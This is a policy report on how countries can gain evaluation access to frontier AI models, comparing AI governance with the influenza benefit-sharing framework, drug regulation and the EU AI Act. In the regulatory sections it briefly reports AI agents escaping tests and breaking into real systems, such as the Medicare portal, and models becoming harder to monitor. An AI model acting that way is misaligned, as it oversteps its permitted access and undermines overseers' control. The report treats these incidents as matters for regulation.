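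Jjingo and colleagues distinguish between training technicians and training scientists. Technicians can learn to apply established methods in days, weeks or months. Scientists must learn to ask their own questions and devise ways of answering them, which takes years and usually a teacher who works with them in person. In AI, a technician could run an existing test on a new model, while a scientist could work out that the test no longer measured what it was meant to.

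If a country funded a master's programme in 2027 and followed H3Africa's timetable, its first students would graduate in 2031. If recent doubling rates held, AI could by then complete software tasks roughly 100 to 4,000 times longer than in 2027. Universities cannot plan a syllabus around the models of 2031, but they can teach statistics, programming and experimental design, which will still be useful, and cover the latest models in short courses and placements that change every year.

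Most countries could learn to govern their own use of AI and to run tests on publicly available models within a year or two, if they started with the engineers, statisticians and regulators they already have. Building the ability to design new tests will take most of a decade, and smaller countries would do better to share a regional institute than to each found their own. Nearly all countries will remain unable to train a frontier model. They will also be unable to inspect a closed one unless its developer agrees or a government can compel the developer to allow it.

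## Can rules on fair partnership and benefit sharing reach AI companies?

A developer is more likely to open a closed model to outsiders if it wants something from them. Partnership codes and benefit sharing, two remedies from global health, rely on this kind of leverage.

### Who enforces the codes in health

Foreign scientists still often publish without local colleagues, a practice that critics call helicopter research or parachute science. A review cited in *Helicopter research* found that one in five articles published from Africa during the COVID-19 pandemic had no African author.

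Researchers who want to enrol patients or take blood usually first need approval from an ethics committee in the country where they work, and some countries also require an agreement on what happens to samples sent abroad. A committee can stop a study before it begins but has little power over samples once they have left the country. In 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded that the Sanger Institute in England return DNA samples, amid allegations that Sanger planned to commercialise work based on them without proper agreements. Sanger denied misusing the samples.

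Funders can attach conditions to a grant. The European Commission, for example, refers applicants to a Global Code of Conduct for research in poorer settings. *Global Surgery as an emerging discipline* proposed in February 2026 that major donors go further and make funding conditional on a charter covering local leadership and data agreements. This is still a proposal, which suggests that funders' enforcement is patchy.

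Journals have power over researchers because careers depend on publication. August, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Equity for Global Health Author Teams within the Publishing Ecosystem* that a researcher's place in the author list can affect promotion and, in some countries, pay. *The Lancet* rejects papers with African data that do not acknowledge African collaborators, according to Mail & Guardian's *‘The Lancet’ journal rejects papers that don’t acknowledge African researchers* (2022).

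Most journals ask for much less. The open-access publisher PLOS has a questionnaire that asks authors without local colleagues to explain why they have none, but *Equity in global health research* points out that editors decide who receives it. By 2023 *PLOS ONE* had applied the policy to about 2 per cent of submissions. Cell Press let authors opt out of a similar form, and *How Springer Nature is promoting equitable partnerships in global research collaborations* describes the Nature journals' disclosure statement as optional. August and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack evidence that their own proposals for fairer authorship work. They also warn against tokenism, in which a team adds a local author in name only.

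### Companies that publish their own work

A frontier developer describes its tests of a new model in a system card, which it publishes itself. No journal editor can reject the card, and the company doesn't need a research grant to write it. A tester in San Francisco can also type prompts in Swahili without approval from an ethics committee in Nairobi.

AI conferences are the nearest equivalent to journals. NeurIPS already asks authors to complete a checklist that includes how they paid people who labelled their data, and its organisers could easily add a question about local partners. This would reach company researchers who want to present a paper, but a company can post the paper on its own website instead. Conferences also accept sponsorship from the companies whose research they would be checking, and they have no control over system cards.

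Public funders can set conditions for universities and for the tests that governments organise themselves. When Singapore's media regulator brought together red-teamers from nine Asian countries, it could decide how to credit them and what to publish. A government could also forbid institutes it funds from testing a company's model unless they may publish the results, but that would work only if the company wanted their help.

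Contracts are a more direct route, because developers pay people in poorer countries to label data and test models. Time reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could build a filter. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. A better contract could have specified how much of that went to the workers.

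Local courts can sometimes also help. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators who had worked for a contractor could sue Meta in Kenya. But a company that dislikes one country's terms can send routine labelling work to another.

Specialist testers are harder for developers to replace than people who label photographs, because few people can judge whether a chatbot's medical advice in Kikuyu is dangerous. A contract for that work could require the developer to name the testers in the system card, tell them which problems it fixed and let them publish their findings after a reasonable delay. Testers would have more bargaining power if they agreed on standard terms through a university or professional association instead of each negotiating alone.

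### How Indonesia won a bargain over influenza

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have shared influenza viruses through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. Scientists use the samples to track new strains, and manufacturers use them to make vaccines. For decades, countries sent samples without asking for anything in return.

Late in 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had hit the country hard. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that Indonesia was reacting to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that developing countries were giving away samples and could not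 afford the resulting vaccines.

Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the samples and borrowed arguments from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives countries control of their genetic resources. Fidler considers the basic sovereignty claim plausible, because no treaty then in force required Indonesia to share. He doubts that a convention meant to conserve biological resources suits H5N1, a virus that governments want to eradicate. The United States argued that withholding samples would violate new international health regulations, but these required countries to share "public health information" and did not expressly mention samples.

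Indonesia's refusal worked, but it took more than four years. The United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, produce vaccines, but the dispute continued. In May 2007 the WHO's members asked its director-general to find ways of sharing the benefits fairly, and that September Indonesia resumed some sharing, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. Talks stalled again in 2009 because rich countries did not want the contracts for samples to include benefits, as *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* describes. Members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

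*Navigating the policy landscape* (Geng and Yu, 2026) explains the PIP Framework's two standard contracts. One covers transfers of viruses between laboratories in the network. The other is a legally binding agreement between the WHO and any outside organisation, such as a vaccine manufacturer, that receives a virus. In return, the recipient promises benefits such as vaccines, medicines, diagnostic tests or licences to its technology. Companies that use the network also pay the WHO a combined $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*.

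| What the framework has produced | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from companies | $350 million |
| Countries supported | 86 |
| Contracts with outside recipients | More than 100 |
| Pandemic vaccines | About 11 per cent of future production |
| Antiviral medicines | Up to 5 million courses of treatment |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 |

The figures come from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The money has already paid for laboratories and staff, and the head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the programme with helping his agency meet a WHO standard that no other African country had reached for both vaccines and medicines. Manufacturers have not yet had to deliver the vaccines they promised, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. Nobody knows how reliably they would deliver them while their home governments were demanding the same doses.

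Indonesia's refusal had force because influenza viruses change, so scientists kept needing new samples from the country. Brazil's laws on biological material slowed foreign access to Zika samples in 2016, but negotiations became unnecessary once the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could collect it there, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts.

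The framework also has a gap that matters for AI. Its binding contracts cover physical virus samples but not genetic sequence data, so a manufacturer that can work from a published sequence may never have to sign one.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

During COVID-19, scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence quickly, but many poor countries waited a long time for vaccines. WHO members later tried to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases, and in May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. It is meant to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of participating manufacturers' production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Members left the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

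In May 2026, WHO members gave negotiators another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a deal, although the negotiators reported "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. They plan three more sessions between January and March 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

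One dispute is about when a company's obligations should begin. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 countries want standard contracts to bind users from the moment they gain access to a pathogen. The European Union and other industrialised countries warn that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage would slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. Both sides accept binding contracts in some form, which is an advance on 2009.

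The other main dispute is about data. African countries have proposed that states or regional centres keep control of samples and raw data, while the EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases. Developed countries also want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. If this is agreed, the WHO will find it hard to demand vaccines from companies that used a sequence, because it may not know which ones did.

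Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, doubts that samples and data give countries reliable leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, its director, Love (2026), argues that companies can often obtain a pathogen elsewhere, so governments should instead impose benefit-sharing obligations when they authorise and buy pandemic products. This makes sense for governments with large markets, but a small country that withheld approval from a pandemic vaccine would mainly hurt its own people. Poor countries would therefore depend, once again, on richer countries being willing to write these obligations into their own rules.

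### What could a country withhold from an AI developer?

A country without a frontier developer may still have something that developers want. It can use this to ask for discounts, such as cheaper API access, or for evaluation access, which would let its own experts test a model more deeply than customers can. Developers will find a discount easier to grant because it also wins them customers.

| What the country could withhold | Do developers need it? | Would others undercut a refusal? | Could it buy evaluation access? |
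|---|---|---|---|
| Language data | Somewhat, to improve smaller languages | Usually, through the web or neighbouring countries | Rarely |
| Health records | For medical products | Often, since hospitals elsewhere can license theirs | Perhaps for the medical product itself |
| Access to its market | Yes, if the market is large | No other country can supply the same customers | Yes, for a large country or a bloc |
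| Minerals | Indirectly, through chipmakers and other suppliers | Depends on the mineral | Only through another government |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Yes, in large amounts | Yes, because many places compete for investment | Possibly, before the company builds |

Language data is hard to withhold. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of speech recordings and refused to sell them to technology companies, preferring to build its own tools. In 2022 OpenAI released a speech-recognition model trained on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio gathered online. Te Hiku objected, but its refusal to sell had not kept the language out of the model. Swahili would be even harder to protect, because people speak it in several countries and no single government controls it.

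Health records are easier to guard, since ministries and hospitals hold them. The United States recently asked African governments for data and biological samples in new funding agreements. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that Ghana would have had to share 25 years of health records for five years of funding. The article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in presenting American aid unfavourably, but other outlets also report that Ghana rejected the terms over data.

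Zimbabwe left a $367 million U.S. health deal in February 2026. Zambia held out until October, when its government said it would sign a revised agreement without the clauses on patient data and specimens (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*). Zimbabwe and Ghana will miss out on the funding, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal As Zimbabwe Rejects Terms* (2026). Zimbabwe's public health physicians had warned that HIV treatment for 1.2 million people could be at risk (Africanews, 2026, *Zambia rejects U.S. health aid over mining partnership ties*).

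A country would usually lose much less by refusing an AI company than by refusing an American health agreement, because its HIV treatment does not depend on the company. But the company would also have less reason to improve its offer. Xinhua counted more than 30 countries that had signed these agreements by July, and a developer seeking medical records could likewise go to whichever country asked for least. Jean Kaseya, who heads the African Union's public health agency, has supported countries that renegotiate. A common African position on health data would give an AI company fewer countries to choose from.

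A country can also sell its old health records only once, because a company that has copied them doesn't need to come back. Influenza researchers, by contrast, always need new samples, and AI developers similarly soon need new test questions. A hospital network that regularly writes new questions from recent cases could ask for evaluation access each time, without handing over its patients' records.

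Minerals give leverage mainly to countries that dominate their supply. China, which produces most of the world's gallium, restricted gallium exports in 2023 during its dispute with the United States over chips. Zambia mines copper, which chipmakers and data-centre builders can also get from Chile or Peru. The US government originally made Zambia's health funding conditional on access to the country's copper and cobalt, so the minerals had some value in the talks, though it is unclear whether they helped Zambia get the data clauses removed. Frontier developers don't usually buy metals themselves, so Zambia would have to seek pressure on them through the US government, which would probably rather offer something else in exchange for copper.

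Developers need energy and sites more directly. A government has the most to offer before construction, when it can ask for evaluation access along with taxes and jobs. But other places with cheap power may ask for less, and a country that needs the investment may not want to risk losing it. After construction the company can't easily move the building, but a government that breaks the agreement to demand more could put off future investors. The government should therefore write any promise of access into the contract before it approves the site.

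### The deals so far

Australia has come closest to combining data centre sites with model evaluation. In April 2026 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic, which agreed to share findings on its models' abilities and risks and to take part in joint safety evaluations. Anthropic also said it would seek to invest in data centres and energy in Australia, according to iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government*. It is unclear whether the company offered evaluations in return for anything, since it has similar agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. An agreement with one developer doesn't bind the others, so the memorandum did not help Australia when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal two months later.

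Singapore has signed agreements with several companies. Its June memorandum with Microsoft covers ways to test frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October Anthropic promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reports that Singapore ranks second among 121 countries for use of Claude relative to population, and that its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February. Singapore also has years of experience in testing models, so it could offer Anthropic customers, money and expertise, and did not have to threaten to withhold anything.

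These agreements are much weaker than the influenza contracts. A memorandum of understanding usually creates no legal duties, and a technical exchange could mean anything from a presentation to a week with an unreleased model. On the day of the Anthropic signing, Singapore's national security minister, K Shanmugam, was still asking companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. The governments with these deals are also rich and already have institutes that can test models. A poorer country with a smaller market would have less to offer companies.

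### How far each remedy can go

Codes on credit and partnership will only partly reach AI companies. Journals and funders can enforce them on university researchers, and conferences can extend them to company scientists who want to publish there. Local partners who work on the tests in system cards will have to get their terms into contracts. This is worth doing because it would be a small burden on developers and would give local testers recognition and a right to publish. Even a well-designed code would not give those testers access to a closed model's internals, because a developer can comply by treating its partners fairly at whatever level of access it already allows.

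Countries could use benefit sharing to gain access to AI models for evaluation, but few have enough leverage to do this alone. Following the example of the influenza framework, they could form a network of institutes that supplies developers with fresh tests in many languages and asks in return for access to new models and a yearly payment. A small testing programme might use $200,000 of computing a year, so a payment of $28 million, the size of the influenza companies', would cover computing at 140 institutes but not salaries.

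Influenza manufacturers have a reason to join a benefit-sharing agreement because they need the right strain to make a vaccine that works. AI companies can sell a model that is unsafe in Telugu, so they would have little reason to join unless large customers or governments insisted on safety tests. Most countries' strongest bargaining tool is therefore access to their markets, and they would gain more from it by acting as a bloc and making evaluation a legal condition of sale.

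## Can states compel disclosure and share reviews, as drug regulators do?

If governments made evaluation a condition of sale, AI models would be treated much like medicines, which companies can't sell until a regulator has reviewed the evidence. Many smaller countries then use that regulator's review instead of repeating it. In its preliminary report, the UN AI Panel warns that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

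### What a drug company must hand over

Governments acquired these powers after disasters. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test it for safety. The next year Congress ordered companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, although an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, Congress also made companies prove that a drug worked and wait for the agency's approval.

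A new drug in the United States now goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the FDA the results and its plan for a trial in people, then waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial.
2. The company runs trials, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. It must report serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening.
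3. It applies for approval and hands over its trial reports, including those of unsuccessful trials, along with data on individual patients, the manufacturing method and the proposed label. The agency's statisticians can redo the company's analysis. A standard review takes about ten months once the agency has accepted the application.
4. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the clinics that ran the trials, where they compare the original records with what the company submitted.
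5. After approval, the company must keep reporting serious side effects and ask permission before making major changes to how it produces the drug.

The last step is necessary because a review before sale doesn't catch everything. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

FDA inspectors can enter a factory at any reasonable time, examine records and take samples. If a company refuses or delays an inspection, the law treats its drugs as adulterated and bars their sale. This applies to factories abroad too. The FDA can't force a foreign plant to admit inspectors, but it can stop the plant's products at the American border.

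A country can therefore regulate a foreign company that wants to sell in its market. Australia's medicines regulator already does this by requiring evidence that overseas factories meet its standards. Australia could make similar demands of OpenAI, which has Australian customers, and could require it to report incidents like the Medicare break-in as a condition of doing business there. The strength of this threat would depend on how valuable the Australian market is to OpenAI.

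Drug regulators also see trade secrets. A company has to describe its manufacturing process to the FDA, which keeps the description confidential. A frontier developer could disclose secrets to its regulator on the same terms, provided the regulator had secure computers and strict rules for staff.

### How trial results became public

Drug companies could submit evidence to a regulator without making it public. The United States opened a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many companies ignored it or entered very little. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trial results that cast doubt on the use of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to publish summaries of its trials.

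That September, editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its organisers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on the American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial, or to measure ten outcomes and report only the one that came out well.

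In 2007 Congress required companies and universities to register most trials of approved drugs and to post summary results, normally within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. The government could have fined the rest thousands of dollars a day, but the researchers found no sign that it had fined anyone.

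Europe went further and published the companies' own reports. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked the European Medicines Agency for its trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, citing commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the refusal in 2010, and the agency began releasing reports on request. Two drug companies sued, but the Tamiflu dispute put more pressure on the agency to disclose, and in 2014 it decided to publish the main clinical reports for new medicines without waiting for requests. Companies may propose redactions, but the agency decides which to accept. In 2020 the EU's highest court confirmed that companies can't assume such reports are confidential.

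The agency's control over redactions would be worth copying for AI. When Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence from a public report, METR could object but could not overrule the decision. A register of tests would also help. A developer can now run a test of dangerous abilities several times, or in several versions, and choose which to describe in a system card. If developers had to register each test before running it, readers would at least know which results were missing.

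### How countries use each other's reviews

The World Health Organization has estimated that fewer than a third of medicines regulators can carry out all their main functions properly. Most countries do not have enough toxicologists, statisticians and inspectors to review every new drug from scratch. Under the WHO's guidance on regulatory reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Reliance lets these countries concentrate on what a foreign review left out.

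| Arrangement | Who relies on the review | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| EU central authorisation | 27 EU countries, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | One scientific assessment leads to a single decision for the whole market |
| UK International Recognition Procedure | Britain | It draws on approvals from seven regulators, including those of the US, the EU, Japan and Singapore, and aims to decide in 60 or 110 days |
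| WHO collaborative procedure | More than 50 national regulators | The WHO shares its confidential reports, and the regulators aim to decide within 90 days |

The third arrangement builds on WHO prequalification, which began with vaccines in 1987 and expanded in 2001 to medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A manufacturer voluntarily submits data on a product. Assessors, many borrowed from national regulators, review the data, and inspectors visit the factory. If the product passes, the WHO adds it to a public list and publishes a summary of its findings. Manufacturers take part because UN agencies and other large buyers use the list. UNICEF, for example, buys vaccines for almost half the world's young children.

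The WHO then gives national regulators its full reports, if the manufacturer agrees, so an official in a small ministry can read the reasoning behind the decision. Prequalification also covers questions that a review for a rich country might omit, such as whether a medicine stays stable in tropical heat and humidity. The nearest equivalent in AI would be testing a model in Swahili or Telugu.

Reliance can also spread one regulator's mistakes, so a foreign review is worth relying on only if the reviewer worked independently of the company. Aviation authorities around the world accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, although the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review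 before letting it fly again.

### The EU's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator these powers over frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU, must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

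The European Commission must normally start by asking for documents. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of national representatives. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before demanding access.

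Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include a model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's employees can reach. Evaluators may inspect and alter the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This would make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

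The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. Developers can object to an expert but can't veto one. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

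Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are much narrower than the EU's powers, because OpenAI chooses what Apollo may examine. But the public may learn less from an EU evaluation than from one of Apollo's. The EU regulation protects business secrets and has no provision on publishing evaluation results. Neither an official in Nairobi nor a member of the UN AI Panel would have a right to see them.

The biggest difference from drug law is that a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before selling a model. A drug company has to persuade the regulator before it can sell a drug, whereas under the AI Act the Commission has to find a reason to intervene after the model is on sale. In an open letter, three civil society groups and several researchers argue that the strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about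 computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules.

The Commission also has few people for the job. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety. The European Medicines Agency has roughly 900 staff and can call on thousands of experts in national agencies.

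### How the EU has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which can alert it to problems it would not know to ask about.

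The requests soon covered the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

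In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not publicly acknowledged evaluating a model, imposing a restriction or issuing a fine. Drug inspectors also begin with paperwork, and this pace is quick for a regulator, though slow compared with AI development.

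The companies may have a legal defence, which a court may eventually have to rule on. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether the law covers models that escape from a test. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but an accident during a laboratory test may not count as such testing, even if an agent attacks a real company. Bloomberg's sources also suggest that the break-ins could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

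### State laws and the White House Accord

American states have relied more on reports and publication than on inspection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. These summaries are confidential, but from 2027 the state will publish anonymised information on incidents.

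A reporting deadline is only useful if the law's definition of a reportable incident covers what goes wrong. California's definition includes losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal hurt nobody, so its developer might not have had to report the break-in under that part of the definition.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish annual findings. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 29 days after its security team recorded it, so a 72-hour rule could shorten such delays considerably, at least for incidents the law covers.

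Illinois has chosen audits, which let someone outside the company check its account. How much an audit law achieves depends on who picks and pays the auditor, which records the auditor can demand and how much the public gets to read. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a separate body to inspect financial auditors. AI auditors will need similar supervision, because otherwise a developer can hire whichever firm is least demanding.

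California's SB 813, in the form that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve independent organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued it over harm its model had caused. The public would mostly have seen the certificate rather than the evidence given to the certifier. This defence could attract companies that would otherwise ignore a voluntary standard, but it could also leave injured people without compensation if a certifier was careless.

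The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers no such reward and imposes no penalty. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still help a company's safety staff in internal arguments, but a company that failed its audit could keep the result private.

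| Law or agreement | What a developer hands over | Who receives it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, incident reports and, if the Commission demands it, access to the model | The Commission and experts it appoints | A summary of training data |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incidents and summaries of internal risk | The state, for incidents and internal risk | The framework and model reports, with anonymised incidents from 2027 |
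| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incidents within 72 hours | A state office | The framework and the office's annual findings |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Evidence for certification, if it wants any | A private certifier | Mainly the certificate |
| White House Accord | Nothing by law | Its own auditor and board | Whatever it publishes |

The US federal government is also working on incident reporting. On 12 November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CNA notes that companies had disclosed some break-ins weeks or months late, and a few only after independent researchers found them.

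China has the nearest equivalent to approval before sale. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public. Regulators had registered several hundred services by 2025. The tests deal largely with political and other forbidden content, so a registered model isn't necessarily safe in the sense Bengio or the UN panel would mean. But the scheme does show that a government can require a check before release without stopping its companies from competing.

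### Ten institutes and three joint tests

An AI version of regulatory reliance would need governments that can review models and are willing to share the results. The AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates. They formed an international network in November 2024, which now has ten members, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

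In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents this as a change of focus towards the science of testing. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates the work. The network has run three joint tests.

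| Joint test | Subject | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, tested on two software platforms | To compare how differences in method affect results |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | To improve testing outside English |
| July 2025 | Agents that might leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks | To develop common practice for testing agents |

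The first exercise showed that much groundwork remained. The members documented their procedures, helped one another fix their code and compared results, and Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says that the published findings are about the testing method, not the model's scores. The second was the ten-language exercise in which the AI grader proved unevenly reliable. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the second and third exercises, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and its companion page on the third, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

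In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on automated testing of language models. It begins with deciding what an evaluation should find out and choosing tests to match. Drug regulators went through a similar stage in the 1990s, when American, European and Japanese regulators worked with industry to agree on common standards for trials and a common format for applications, so that an official in Tokyo could follow an application written for Washington.

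No member of the network is known to accept another's test in place of its own. Members came closest in late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That was cooperation between two well-equipped bodies, not a small country relying on a large one. The institutes also test unreleased models under agreements with developers, who may not want the details shared with eight other governments.

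National interests are another obstacle. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, says in its account of the network's December 2025 meeting that the institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. All governments advocate for their own interests, but this gives a country that competes with American companies a reason to want its own tests. Medicines regulators reduce the same problem by publishing the reasons for their decisions, so that others can see whether the evidence supports those decisions.

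### Is a model enough like a medicine?

An approved drug stays the same, but a developer can change an AI model every few weeks. Regulators already handle some products that change. Manufacturers update influenza vaccines every year without repeating the full trials, because regulators have approved the method and check only what is new. The FDA also lets makers of AI medical devices describe future changes and how they will test them, so they don't need a new approval for each change. A frontier AI developer could do the same for routine updates, with a new review if a model's abilities passed an agreed threshold. This would be difficult because models sometimes gain abilities that no one planned.

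Speed is a harder problem. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, then by the end of a ten-month review the newest models in the laboratory could be handling tasks nearly six times longer than the model under review could. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by only about three months on average, so users might download an unreviewed model instead.

Slow drug approval also has drawbacks. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law and had fallen in other countries too. Regulators can review much faster when they prepare. The FDA followed the trials of the first COVID-19 vaccine as they ran, and authorised it for emergency use three weeks after the company applied. An AI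 regulator with staff inside the developer during training could do most of its work before release.

AI evaluations also lack agreed endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures, such as survival after a year. Benchmarks go out of date within months, and nobody knows what score would show that a model is safe enough. But drug regulation began without settled standards. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" studies in 1962, eight years before the FDA set out in detail what that meant. The requirement gave companies and scientists a reason to develop better methods. A government could start by requiring AI developers to file their evidence, and later set pass marks for the few dangers that evaluators can measure well.

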